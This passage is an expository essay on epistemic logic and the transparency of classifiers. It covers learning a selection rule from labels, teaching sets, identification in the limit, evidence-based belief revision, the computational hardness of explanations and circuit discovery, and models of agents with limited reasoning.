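The author with 19 candidates can find out more about the selection program by asking the editor for a rule, or by submitting papers and seeing which ones get in. Either way, she rules out candidates. Liu and Lorini extend their logic with an operator for this. They write [φ]ψ for "ψ holds after the agent discards every classifier under which φ fails for some instance". The candidates she keeps are

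Φ^φ = {*f* ∈ Φ : φ holds for every instance under *f*}

and the set of instances stays the same. [φ]ψ is true if ψ is true once only Φ^φ is left. It is also true, by default, if φ fails for some instance under the actual classifier, because an agent can't learn a falsehood in this sense.

To represent a single observed label, we have to describe the instance in full. Let *si*, *or*, *cl* and *an* mean that a paper is significant, original, clear and anonymous, respectively. If the program accepts a paper that has every feature except clarity, the author updates with (*si* ∧ *or* ∧ ¬*cl* ∧ *an*) → t(1). Updating with t(1) alone would mean learning that the program accepts every paper, which is false under all 19 candidates. If there are infinitely many features, the logic can express that she saw a particular label only if finitely many of them distinguish the instance from all others.

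The new operator makes the logic more convenient but no more expressive, since Liu and Lorini give rules for translating every formula that contains it into one that doesn't. For example, suppose φ holds for every instance. Then □_F(□_Iφ → t(1)) is true before the author learns φ exactly when she will know afterwards that the program accepts her paper. The formula means that she already knows that the program accepts her paper if φ holds for every instance. Because of these translations, the extended logic is also complete and decidable.

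### From 19 candidates to 5

Suppose the author's paper is significant, original and anonymous but unclear, and the program accepts it. Five of the 19 candidates would have rejected it, so 14 remain. She now knows the label but has no explanation for it, because "original or clear" and "significant" are both still possible rules for anonymous papers.

The editor then tells her that the program accepts every original, anonymous paper, which leaves six candidates. Liu and Lorini use this update as an example and show that the author then knows that some part of "original and anonymous" explains the acceptance. She doesn't know whether the explanation is anonymity alone or both properties together. One of the six candidates accepts every anonymous paper, and under that rule anonymity is the whole explanation. The other five require originality too.

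Finally, a colleague submits an anonymous paper with none of the other three features, and the program rejects it. This eliminates the most lenient rule and leaves five candidates. "Original and anonymous" is an abductive explanation of her paper's acceptance under all five, so she knows why it got in. She still doesn't know the function, because the program might accept an unoriginal paper that is significant, or one that is clear, or only one that is both, or none.

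| What she has learned | Candidates left | Labels she knows (of 16) | Labels she can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the original three facts | 19 | 9 | 8 |
| the program accepted her paper | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| it accepts every original, anonymous paper | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| it rejects a paper that is only anonymous | 5 | 13 | 12 |

In the last step she learns about a bad paper that isn't hers, which rules out just one candidate but gives her four explanations at once. Acceptances can show that originality and anonymity are enough, but only a rejection can show that originality is needed, because from acceptances alone she could never exclude the rule that accepts every anonymous paper.

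Two labels would have been enough to explain why the program accepted her paper. If the program accepts a paper that is only original and anonymous, it must accept hers too, because adding features never turns an acceptance into a rejection. She already knew that anonymity is needed, and if the program also rejects a paper that is only anonymous, then originality is needed too.

Once an agent reaches any of the four grades of transparency from the last section, she keeps it however much more she learns. Whether a combination of features explains a label depends only on the function and the set of instances. An update changes neither, so whatever explains a label under every candidate function still does so under the ones that remain.

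An agent could lose an explanation if updates also removed instances. Suppose the conference announced that it would no longer receive papers whose only feature is anonymity, and we deleted these papers from *S*. One of the five remaining rules accepts any anonymous paper that has at least one other feature, so it would now accept every anonymous paper in *S*. Under that rule, originality would no longer be needed, and the author would lose her explanation.

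### How many labels identify the function?

If the program in fact accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, three labels are enough to exclude the other 18 candidates: acceptance of an anonymous paper that is only original, acceptance of one that is only clear, and rejection of one that is only significant. If the program requires at least two of the three features, the author needs six labels: acceptances of the three anonymous papers with exactly two features, and rejections of the three with exactly one.

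In both cases, she needs the label of every *weakest accepted* paper, which the program would reject if it lost any one feature, and of every *strongest rejected* paper, which the program would accept if it gained any one feature. Here we consider only anonymous papers and their other three features. These labels are enough, because every other accepted paper has all the features of some weakest accepted one and more, and every other rejected paper has only some of the features of a strongest rejected one. Each label is also necessary, except that of the paper with full marks, which she knows from the start. If we reverse only one of the other labels, we get another rule on which adding a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

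| Rule for anonymous papers | Number of such rules | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| accept all | 1 | 1 |
| one particular feature | 3 | 2 |
| either of two particular features | 3 | 3 |
| both of two particular features | 3 | 3 |
| all three features | 1 | 3 |
| any of the three features | 1 | 4 |
| one particular feature, or both of the others | 3 | 4 |
| one particular feature, and at least one of the others | 3 | 4 |
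| at least two of the three features | 1 | 6 |

In computer science, a *teaching set* is a collection of labelled instances that only one candidate fits. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns in the 1990s defined the *teaching dimension* of a set of candidates as the number of labels a teacher needs to teach the hardest candidate, which here is six.

An editor who knows the rule can pick out the three papers whose labels identify it as "original or clear". The author doesn't know in advance which papers those are, but she never needs more than six submissions. She starts with seven unknown labels and can first submit a paper that is anonymous and original but nothing else. If the program accepts it, it also accepts original papers that are significant or clear. If the program rejects it, it also rejects papers that are only anonymous. Either way, her first submission settles at least two labels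 and leaves at most five.

This agrees with a general result that Georges Hansel proved in 1966. If more features never hurt and there are *n* of them, a learner who chooses her queries well needs at most

C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) + C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1)

labels, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *n*, and for some rules she can't do better. With three features, this gives 3 + 3 = 6. With 20 features, it gives 352,716.

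Without prior knowledge, she would need to see every label, because an instance she hadn't seen could have either one. That means 16 labels for four features and 1,048,576 for 20. If she knows that more features never hurt, she needs about a third as many labels with 20 features, but that still means submitting 352,716 papers, which is too many to be practical.

Asking about whole rules can help much more. In the 1980s, Dana Angluin distinguished *membership queries*, which ask for the label of an instance, from *equivalence queries*, which propose a rule. The answer to an equivalence query is either "yes" or an instance that the proposed rule labels wrongly. Suppose the author first proposes that the program rejects everything, and the editor replies with a paper that it accepts. The author removes that paper's good features one at a time, restoring any feature whose removal makes the program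 reject the paper. The features that remain form a prime implicant for acceptance, which she adds to her proposal before asking again. If there are 20 features and the rule has five such prime implicants, she needs at most 100 membership queries and six equivalence queries.

This method finds the same combinations that serve as abductive explanations, so the author can explain many acceptances before she knows the whole rule. But someone must be able to check her proposals against the actual function. A user who has only the program can test a proposed rule on as many instances as she likes but still can't be sure it is right about the rest.

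### Certainty, and being right without it

An agent can always identify the function eventually if there are finitely many instances, since she can look at every label, but she may never be able to if there are infinitely many. Learning theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, often for grammars, where a child hears finitely many sentences and has to arrive at rules that generate infinitely many. In *Knowing One's Limits*, Gierasimczuk (2010) linked learning theory to the logics of knowledge and belief. *Finite Identification from the Viewpoint of Epistemic Update* (2011) treats a learner's conjectures as states of information and connects changes of conjecture with updates.

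In *finite identification*, a learner receives true observations one by one, in any order. She may guess only once and must be right, so she has to wait until she is certain. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition under which she can always succeed. Each possible world must have a finite set of observations that are all true in that world but not all true in any other. The paper calls this set a *definite finite tell-tale*.

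To apply the condition to classifiers, we can treat each candidate as a world and each label as an observation. A definite finite tell-tale is then a finite teaching set, and the condition becomes:

*For every candidate in Φ, there is a finite set of labelled instances that fits that candidate and no other.*

The condition is sufficient because the agent can wait until the labels she has seen include one of these sets. It is also necessary. Suppose she guesses *f* after seeing finitely many labels, all of which also fit another candidate *g*. If *g* were the actual function, she could have seen the same labels and would have wrongly guessed *f*. *Learning Action Models* (2015) uses tell-tales made of before-and-after pairs for an agent learning what an action does. These pairs are much like an instance and its label.

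Suppose a program considers only the length of a paper. The author knows that it either accepts papers up to some maximum number of pages or accepts papers of any length. If the maximum is 12 pages, she can be certain of it after seeing the program accept a 12-page paper and reject a 13-page one. But if there is no maximum, no finite set of labels can show this, because the maximum could always be one page more than the longest paper she has seen it accept. The condition fails for this one candidate, so the set of candidates is not finitely identifiable.

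She can still settle on the truth by believing that there is no maximum until she sees a rejection, and from then on that the maximum is the length of the longest paper she has seen accepted. If she eventually sees the label of every length, then from some point on her belief is correct and never changes. Learning theorists call this *identification in the limit*. Gierasimczuk (2023) explains in *Inductive Inference and Epistemic Modal Logic* that the learner ends up with a belief that no further true information will overturn but, unlike in finite identification, she is not certain of it. For example, if the program has no maximum, the author's belief is correct from the beginning, but she never finds out that it is correct.

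Even this is impossible if she sees only acceptances, for example by reading the published proceedings. Suppose she had a method that always settled on the truth. If she sees only one-page papers, she must eventually conclude that the maximum is one page, since it might be. If two-page papers then appear, she must eventually conclude that it is two, and so on. If the program has no maximum, she could see exactly this sequence, and she would change her mind forever. Gierasimczuk discusses the same problem in terms of sets of numbers. If the author knew that there was *some* maximum, she could settle on it by always guessing the length of the longest paper so far, but she could never be certain that a longer one wasn't coming.

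Often she wants to know less than the whole function. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, represent a question as a division of the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. "Which function is it?" puts each candidate in its own group, while "Does the program accept a 12-page paper?" has only two groups, and a single label answers it. The author with five candidates knows why her paper got in, but not which rule the program uses.

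The three prove that if any method settles on the true answer to a question, so does a very simple form of ordinary belief revision. The agent ranks the worlds by plausibility beforehand, discards those that her observations rule out, and believes whatever holds in the most plausible worlds that are left. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable ranking exists. In the page-limit example, an agent who ranks "no maximum" first will succeed, but one who prefers the lowest maximum that fits her observations will keep raising her answer forever if there is no maximum.

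What she can learn also depends on how she revises her ranking. Under *minimal revision*, she moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the latest observation to the top and leaves the rest of the order alone. Suppose a program accepts only theoretical papers, only experimental papers, or both, and she sees only acceptances. She has to rank "both" below the other two, because if it were at the top, no acceptance could ever displace it. When she sees a theoretical paper, she moves "only theoretical" to the top. When she then sees an experimental one, she moves "only experimental" to the top, although she has already seen a paper that contradicts it. She can keep switching between the two forever without reaching "both". An agent who permanently discarded refuted candidates would reach it after these two papers.

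Baccini and colleagues show that minimal revision nevertheless works for every finitely identifiable set of candidates, if the agent initially considers them all equally plausible. The author with 19 candidates could safely use minimal revision. Some of their results don't hold when observations may be mistaken.

### Losing transparency

So far, everything the agent learned was true. In evidence models, she may accept false evidence and later reject it. Van Benthem and Pacuit define three relevant operations:

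- **Ruling out worlds.** She learns from an infallible source that φ is true. Only the φ-worlds remain, and she cuts each evidence set down to them, dropping any set that becomes empty.
- **Adding evidence.** She accepts φ as evidence, so the set of φ-worlds becomes one of her evidence sets.
- **Removing evidence.** She discards every evidence set that lies inside the set of φ-worlds.

For plain facts, statements that don't mention her own attitudes, the effects are as follows:

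| Operation | *K* | □ | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruling out worlds | can gain, can't lose | can gain or lose | can gain or lose |
| adding evidence | no change | can gain, can't lose | can gain or lose |
| removing evidence | no change | can lose, can't gain | can gain or lose |

On Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definition, what the agent has to learn therefore depends on which condition she fails. In their model with the missing input, the data are absent at *v*₂, so she has to rule out *v*₂. Even if many reliable people assure her that the data are there, she won't satisfy *K*a until she can rule out that they are wrong.

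The model with the missing output is easier to fix. The output is false at *v*₂, so the agent can either rule out *v*₂ or accept evidence that the output is true. In the model with the missing procedure, α holds only at *v*₁, not at the actual world *w*. Ruling out worlds can't help, because each of her evidence sets contains *w* and would still contain it afterwards. She can satisfy □α only by accepting false evidence. If she accepts {*v*₁}, all three conditions hold and the algorithm becomes transparent to her.

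More evidence can also make a transparent algorithm opaque again. Suppose a face-recognition program reports *p*, that two photographs show the same person. The report is true at world *w* and false at world *v*, and the user's evidence sets are {*w*} and {*w*, *v*}, so she believes *p*. Suppose she also satisfies the other two conditions because the input and the procedure hold at both worlds. Then a friend tells her that the photographs show different people, and she adds {*v*} to her evidence. Because {*w*} and {*v*} have no world in common, she now has two scenarios, and one of them leaves open only *v*, where *p* is false. She therefore no longer believes *p*, and the program is opaque to her, although she has learned nothing about the program and the friend may be wrong.

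Van Benthem and Pacuit state exactly when such changes happen. For plain facts, she has evidence for ψ after accepting φ if and only if □ψ ∨ *K*(φ → ψ) was true before, meaning that she already had evidence for ψ or knew that it followed from φ. She believes ψ after accepting φ if and only if ψ passes two tests. First, ψ must hold at every world left open when φ is added to each largest collection of her old evidence that is compatible with φ. Second, ψ must hold at every world left open by each old scenario that conflicts with φ. In the example, the friend's report fails the first test, since {*w*, *v*} is compatible with it and the two together leave only *v* open.

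If the user finds out that her friend was looking at different photographs, she can remove {*v*}, and the program becomes transparent to her again. But removing evidence for a statement doesn't always end belief in it. The user who combined the manual's claim about heads with her colleague's claim about noses has no single piece of evidence that by itself shows the program checks both, so if she removes every piece of evidence that does, she removes nothing and still believes it.

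The 2023 conditions of Petrolo and colleagues work differently. In finite models, they reduce to having evidence about how the program treats each photograph. Adding evidence can never destroy this, so contrary testimony can't make a transparent classifier opaque again, but ruling out worlds can. The agent's two colleagues, for example, each wrongly told her that the program applies a certain process to one photograph and not to the other. If she learns for certain that it doesn't apply the process to the cat, she loses her only evidence that it does, and the classifier becomes opaque to her. This is an improvement, because her earlier evidence was wrong, but it means the classifier was transparent to her only while she was misinformed.

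Requiring correct evidence for the procedure avoids this. Truthfully ruling out worlds never removes the actual world, so an evidence set that contains the actual world never becomes empty. Adding evidence doesn't change the set. Once the agent has correct evidence for the procedure, she can therefore lose it only by discarding it.

An agent can have correct evidence for a procedure and yet stop believing that the program follows it. Suppose the program compares bone structure in world *w* and hair in world *v*, and the user has read an accurate manual, which gives her the evidence set {*w*}. If a confident colleague then tells her that the program compares hair, she suspends judgement. She still has the correct evidence, but it would be odd to say that she still understands the program. It seems better to require that she also believe the program follows the procedure, on the basis of a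 justification that contains the actual world. False testimony can then make a program opaque to someone who used to understand it, as surely happens to real people.

Under this stricter requirement, even learning a truth can make a program opaque. Van Benthem and colleagues describe an agent who believes *q* but would stop believing it whether she learned *p* or not-*p*. The dog classifier is a simpler case. The manual says that it checks heads, and the colleague says that it checks noses. In fact, it checks only heads. The user correctly believes that it checks heads, and her justification, the manual's set {1, 2}, contains the actual world 1. She then learns for certain that the program doesn't check both, which rules out world 2. The manual's set shrinks to {1} and the colleague's to {3}. These sets conflict, so she no longer believes that the program checks heads.

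She can recover by submitting the photograph of the cat, in which only the head is dog-like. Of the four rules she started with, only "head alone" labels it "dog", so when the program returns that label, she knows the rule.

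## Does having the whole program make it transparent?

The user of the dog classifier needed a well-chosen photograph to get down to one candidate. An engineer who has the program's code starts with one, because the code determines every label. In the logic of Liu and Lorini, that is all she needs. If the actual function is the only candidate, φ holds under every candidate (□_Fφ) exactly when it holds under the actual one, so

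□_Fφ ↔ φ

is true for every formula φ and every instance. In other words, the engineer knows everything about the classifier that the logic can express. Replacing φ with AXp(λ, *x*), we get that λ explains a label if and only if she knows that it does. If there are finitely many instances, every label has an explanation, so she knows an explanation of every decision the program could make.

This conclusion is hard to believe. Anyone can download the weights of many large neural networks, but researchers who have them still work for years to find out what the networks are doing.

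### Logical omniscience

The derivation depends on an idealisation called *logical omniscience*, which Halpern and Pucella define in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* as knowing all tautologies and all the logical consequences of what one knows. This follows from treating knowledge as truth in every world the agent can't rule out. If φ and φ → ψ are both true in all those worlds, then so is ψ, and she knows it without reasoning. Halpern and Pucella mention that this causes trouble in computer security. Some encryption is safe only because an intruder can't factor a very large number, but a logically omniscient intruder who had read the number would know its factors.

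Knowledge and belief in evidence models have the same property, since each requires truth at every world in some fixed set. But an agent has evidence for whatever follows from one piece of her evidence, and not always for what follows from two pieces together, so □φ and □(φ → ψ) don't guarantee □ψ.

This restriction doesn't help with programs, because a whole program can be a single premise. Suppose a user downloads a network as one file from a source she accepts. Her evidence set contains only worlds where the program has exactly that code, so she has evidence for every label and every explanation, even those that take a million steps to derive. If she instead gets the weights from one source and the arrangement of the layers from another, she may have no evidence even for a label that she could work out from the two together in a minute.

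One could defend the models by reading *K* as "her information settles that", which makes the derivation harmless because the code does settle every label. But *K* is then the wrong operator for defining transparency, at least if transparency is supposed to be something a person gains by studying a program she already has.

### What explanations cost

Computer scientists have measured how much computation it takes to derive an explanation from a classifier's code. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare three kinds of classifier that take yes-or-no features as input. A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time until it reaches a label. A *perceptron* adds up the weights of the features that are present and accepts the instance if the total reaches a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network with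 layers of such sums, in which each hidden neuron replaces a negative total with zero.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this combination of feature values guarantee the label? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer feature values guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing *k* or fewer features change it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
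| How many instances with these feature values does the classifier accept? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that a computer can answer in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier. For NP problems, a computer can quickly verify a "yes" given the right hint, and for coNP problems it can quickly verify a "no". For Σ₂ᵖ problems, it can quickly verify a "yes" if it also has a device that answers NP questions instantly. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Nearly all experts believe that the complete problems in these classes have no polynomial-time solution.

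Perceptrons are easy to explain because their features contribute separately. For example, one rule accepts only anonymous papers with at least two of the other three features. For these papers, the rule is a perceptron that gives each of the three features a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 2. To check whether being original and clear guarantees an anonymous paper's acceptance, we assume the paper is not significant. The total is still 2, so the paper is accepted. Counting the instances a perceptron rejects is harder because it can amount to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, though a computer can approximate the number efficiently.

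The second question in the table is about short explanations, and an abductive explanation need not be the shortest. For example, a program might accept a paper if it is anonymous and either original or both significant and clear. For a paper with full marks, "significant, clear and anonymous" is then an abductive explanation, but "original and anonymous" is shorter. Shortening the full description, as before, finds an abductive explanation with one check per feature. For a decision tree, this is quick, but finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete. For a neural network, even a single check is coNP-complete.

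Barceló and colleagues also show that finding a small change to the input that reverses the label is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result relies on a further assumption about complexity classes and limits how many digits the weights have.

Later results are mostly discouraging. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) show in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that some explanations that describe changes to the instance are hard even to approximate. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) concerns neural additive models, which process each feature in a separate small network and add up the results. For these models, the number of checks needed to find a shortest explanation grows only linearly. But if each small network can process several features together, even a small fixed number, the problem becomes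 as hard as for neural networks in general.

### Why checking an explanation is hard

The coNP result for neural networks has a short proof. It uses the problem of deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology, which is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues turn any such formula into a question about a network:

1. Take a formula built with "not", "and" and "or", and treat its letters as features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.
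2. Build a network that computes it. A neuron for "not *x*" outputs max(0, 1 − *x*). A neuron for "*x* and *y*" outputs max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. "*x* or *y*" means the same as "not (not *x* and not *y*)", so it needs no new kind of neuron. A computer can do all this in polynomial time.
3. Run the network on the instance that has no features. If the output is 0, the formula is false in that case, so it isn't a tautology.
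4. If the output is 1, ask whether the *empty* combination of features guarantees this label. It does if and only if the network outputs 1 for every instance, which means that the formula is a tautology.

A fast method for checking explanations would therefore also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, and P would equal NP.

In Liu and Lorini's notation, the last step is to determine whether □_I t(1) is true. An agent with the network's code has only one candidate for the network, so she knows the answer, whichever formula we started from. Knowing everything about every network whose code she has is therefore at least as hard as recognising every tautology.

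### Looking for the mechanism

Explanations in terms of features don't describe how a network computes its answer. Someone who has the weights may hope to find that out by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, assuming full access to a multilayer perceptron.

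A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. Deciding whether a network has one with at most *u* neurons is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work for one given input. If it has to work for every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, since even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on all inputs. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

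Some more modest questions are easy. One can find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another by running the network on the pictures. It is also easy to find a sufficient circuit for one input and identify one neuron that the circuit needs, though the circuit's other neurons may be superfluous. If the whole network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, then removing the neurons one by one, in any order, must at some point turn the output from right to wrong. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

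Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have a small example of how misleading such shortcuts can be. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components, whose outputs it combines with "exclusive or" (⊕), which is 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The components compute

*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, and *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂

Everything cancels except *x*₂, which is the network's output. The first three components form a sufficient circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves a working circuit, so it is not minimal. The second and fourth components also form a sufficient circuit, with no superfluous components. Someone who found only this second circuit would conclude that the network computes *x*₂ by combining *x*₁ with *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, and would miss the component that computes *x*₂ directly.

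Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits in small image classifiers. They compared the usual method, which tests a circuit on sampled inputs, with one that proves the circuit stays close to the network throughout a small region around those inputs. On handwritten digits, the usual method took 0.3 seconds on average, but only 19% of its circuits stayed close throughout the region. The proof-based method took about ten minutes, and all its circuits stayed close, with an average of 16 neurons instead of 13. Across four sets of images, the share of the usual method's circuits that stayed close ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. The proofs depend on verification tools that still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

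### What hardness shows about a particular network

These results describe how the work grows, in the worst case, over a whole family of networks, so strictly speaking they show nothing about any single network. The conference program has four features, so an author with its code can try all 16 kinds of paper in an afternoon. A computer can still try every kind with 20 features, but with 300 there are more kinds than atoms in the observable universe, and she needs a cleverer method or some luck.

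The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and nobody would get them by training on photographs of dogs. The agent's network may well be easier to explain, since trained networks could have some structure that makes explanation easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. But a method can fail on an easy problem too, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Programs that solve NP-complete problems also often do well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating questions about circuits for a single input into a form that such programs can handle.

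An easy problem doesn't guarantee transparency either. No one could read a decision tree with a million branches, but a computer can quickly check an explanation of one of its decisions. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions of it refer to people. Complexity also isn't relative to an agent in the way opacity is. Someone who built a network from a tautology and kept the proof knows that the network accepts every input, however hard that would be for anyone else to discover.

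The results undermine the inference from "she has the weights" to "she knows the explanations". If the standard assumptions are true, no fast method can derive the explanations from the weights in every case, so whether she knows an explanation depends on what she has worked out.

### Programs that no method can analyse

If a classifier has finitely many yes-or-no features, an agent could in principle find every explanation by trying every instance. For programs in general, she may not be able to find every explanation even with unlimited time.

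The code of the earlier program, which looks only at a paper's length and may have a page limit, could work as follows. Given a paper of *n* pages, it searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, none greater than *n*, and an exponent *k* from 3 to *n*, such that *a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ = *c*ᵏ. It rejects the paper if it finds such numbers and accepts it otherwise.

The code is a few lines long and always produces an answer. It has no page limit because, by Fermat's Last Theorem, no such numbers exist, but nobody proved the theorem until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. In Liu and Lorini's models, an author who read the code in 1950 would have had one candidate left and so would have known that there was no limit.

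Wiles's proof settled this case, but no single method can settle every such case. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no method can decide from the code of every program whether the program has a given *non-trivial* property of input–output behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

Suppose, for example, that we had a method for telling whether a program accepts every paper. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that ignores the paper, runs *P*, and then accepts. The new program accepts every paper if *P* stops, and otherwise it never answers. We could therefore use our method to find out whether *P* stops, but Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. The same problem arises even if we consider only programs that always answer. We could write a program that accepts an *n*-page paper unless *P* stops within *n* steps. This program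 always answers, and it has a page limit if and only if *P* stops.

Rice's theorem shows how strong the idealisation is, because an agent who knew every truth about the behaviour of every program she had read would know more than any computer could work out. The theorem doesn't apply, however, to the dog classifier or to any ordinary neural network with finitely many possible inputs.

### Knowing the model

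Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, finds another hidden assumption in the standard semantics, which is that agents know the model that describes them.

Artemov begins with worlds that are complete descriptions, including of what each agent knows. For an agent, a world *v* is *accessible* from a world *u* if everything she knows at *u* is true at *v*, so whatever she knows is true at every accessible world. The standard semantics also requires the converse, that she knows whatever is true at every accessible world. Artemov calls models that satisfy the converse *fully explanatory* and shows that many don't. The simplest exception has a single world, where *p* is true but the agent doesn't know it. That world is the only one accessible from itself, so *p* is true at every accessible world without her knowing it.

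An agent who knew the model could see that *p* is true in all the accessible worlds and conclude that *p*. This is why Artemov describes the standard models as "epistemic models commonly known to all agents". Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. With one agent and one statement *p*, there are four possible worlds, since *p* can be true or false and she may or may not know which. Of the 15 models that can be formed from one or more of these worlds, only seven are fully explanatory. Those seven contain either both or neither of the worlds where she is ignorant.

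The standard semantics can represent someone who doesn't know that *p* only by adding a world where *p* is false. Artemov gives two examples where this goes wrong. In one, someone knows the axioms of arithmetic but not a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and there is no consistent world where the axioms are true and the theorem is false. In the other, Ann is about to bet on a coin toss and has no idea that the stakes are too high for her to play without insurance. Adding worlds where the stakes are lower would represent her as someone who wonders about the stakes and would hurry to buy insurance.

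Both problems arise with classifiers. An engineer who has the code but hasn't worked out an explanation is like the person who knows the axioms. Adding a second candidate, under which the explanation is wrong, would represent her ignorance, but that candidate would contradict the code. Petrolo and colleagues describe a user who has never thought of head shape, and this user is like Ann. In Liu and Lorini's models, everyone knows the full list of features, so the models can't represent this user.

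The assumption is especially awkward when the subject is ignorance of a mechanism, because the model has to specify the mechanism. Anyone who models the dog classifier using only worlds where it checks heads has made its user know that it does, even if they only meant to record a fact about the program. The model of the conference author likewise contains 19 functions with 16 labels each. She was told three facts, and working out those functions from them takes some effort, but in the model she already knows everything that follows from them.

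Artemov would keep the standard models. Every model of the more general kind is part of a standard one, so we can use the extra worlds as "scaffolding" to define the worlds we want and then remove them. In Ann's case, this leaves two worlds, heads and tails. In both, the stakes are too high and she doesn't know it.

This solves Ann's problem better than the engineer's. Artemov's worlds still obey the laws of S5, so agents still know every tautology and everything that follows in that logic from what they know. The person who knows the axioms of arithmetic can fail to know a theorem only because propositional logic can't derive it from them. But if the engineer knows a rule such as "anonymous, and original or clear", the label of each kind of paper follows by propositional logic alone, so she knows all 16 labels. She would still know every label if the rule had 300 features and filled a book.

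## How can an agent with limited reasoning be represented?

Suppose the conference's editor publishes the selection rule: the program accepts papers that are anonymous and either original or clear. The program has rejected the author's new paper, which is significant and anonymous but neither original nor clear. She has read the rule and the rejection letter but hasn't worked out why the paper failed. Let *e* be the statement that "neither original nor clear" is an abductive explanation of the rejection. In Liu and Lorini's models she already knows *e*, because the rule leaves only one candidate classifier.

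In *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, Rossi (2025) distinguishes two kinds of limits on real people's reasoning. They have *computational* limits when the reasoning is too long or complex for them. Someone may see that two negations in front of a statement cancel out but lose track of 100,000. They have *conceptual* limits when they lack a concept. Someone who knows that the naked mole-rat is a mammal can't conclude that it is a mammal or ectothermic if she has no idea what "ectothermic" means and no other word for it. The author's limit is computational, since she understands every word of the rule. The user of the dog classifier who has never thought of head shape has a conceptual limit. Most of the repairs logicians have proposed suit only one kind of limit.

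### Asking the agent's own procedure

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed giving the agent a procedure for computing what she knows. As Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, describe it, the procedure takes a statement and the information available to the agent, and it must eventually answer "yes", "no" or "?". The answer "?" means that it can't tell. If we write *X*φ for "the agent explicitly knows φ", the truth condition is:

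*X*φ is true if the agent's procedure answers "yes" to φ.

*K*φ keeps its truth condition but now represents the agent's *implicit* knowledge, which is everything that follows from her information, whether or not she has worked it out.

Suppose the author's procedure only reads off labels. When asked whether the program rejects a certain kind of paper, the procedure applies the published rule and returns the answer. It returns "?" for any other question. She then explicitly knows that the program rejects her paper, and *K*e is true, but *X*e is false. We can represent her ignorance without adding a second candidate to the model, so nothing in the model contradicts the rule she has read.

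A procedure can also be wrong. Halpern and Pucella call it *sound* if it answers "yes" only to statements the agent implicitly knows and "no" only to statements she doesn't. An agent with one candidate implicitly knows every truth about the classifier, so her procedure is sound exactly when it is never wrong about the classifier. To keep her procedure sound, an author who hasn't worked out *e* must answer "?" rather than "no", because "no" would mean that she doesn't implicitly know *e*, and she does.

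The definition also sets no time limit on the agent's procedure. A procedure that tries all 16 kinds of paper answers every question about explanations correctly. With 300 features, the same procedure would take longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually stop, so an agent who had it would explicitly know every explanation. A realistic model of an agent therefore has to give her a fast procedure.

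In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella replaces the arbitrary procedure with a list of inference rules. The agent explicitly knows whatever she can derive from her observations using the rules. His main example is an intruder who intercepts encrypted messages and can open them with the right key but can't break the code. If the intruder has an encrypted secret, an encrypted copy of the key that opens it, and the key that opens that copy, the rules yield the secret. The logic also keeps *K*, so it can express that someone else implicitly knows the intruder can't derive the secret. Similarly, the editor could know that the author can't derive *e*, which would be a good reason to send her an explanation.

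Suppose the author's only inference rule is to apply the published criteria to a full description of a paper. She can then derive the label of any paper she can describe, but she can't derive *e*, which concerns all papers that are neither original nor clear. If we add rules for reasoning about many papers at once and for checking that an explanation contains nothing superfluous, *e* becomes derivable. But then she explicitly knows *e* immediately, however long the derivation is. So the deductive version can represent someone who lacks a rule, but not someone who has all the rules and hasn't used them yet.

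Pucella suggests choosing rules for which a fast procedure can decide what is derivable. For neural networks, checking whether a combination of features guarantees a label is coNP-complete. So unless P equals NP, any such rules that derive only true conclusions must miss some combinations that do guarantee a label.

Observations in these models can be false, so the user with the out-of-date manual could explicitly "know" that her program compares bone structure when it actually compares hair. Pucella concedes that some might prefer to call this belief.

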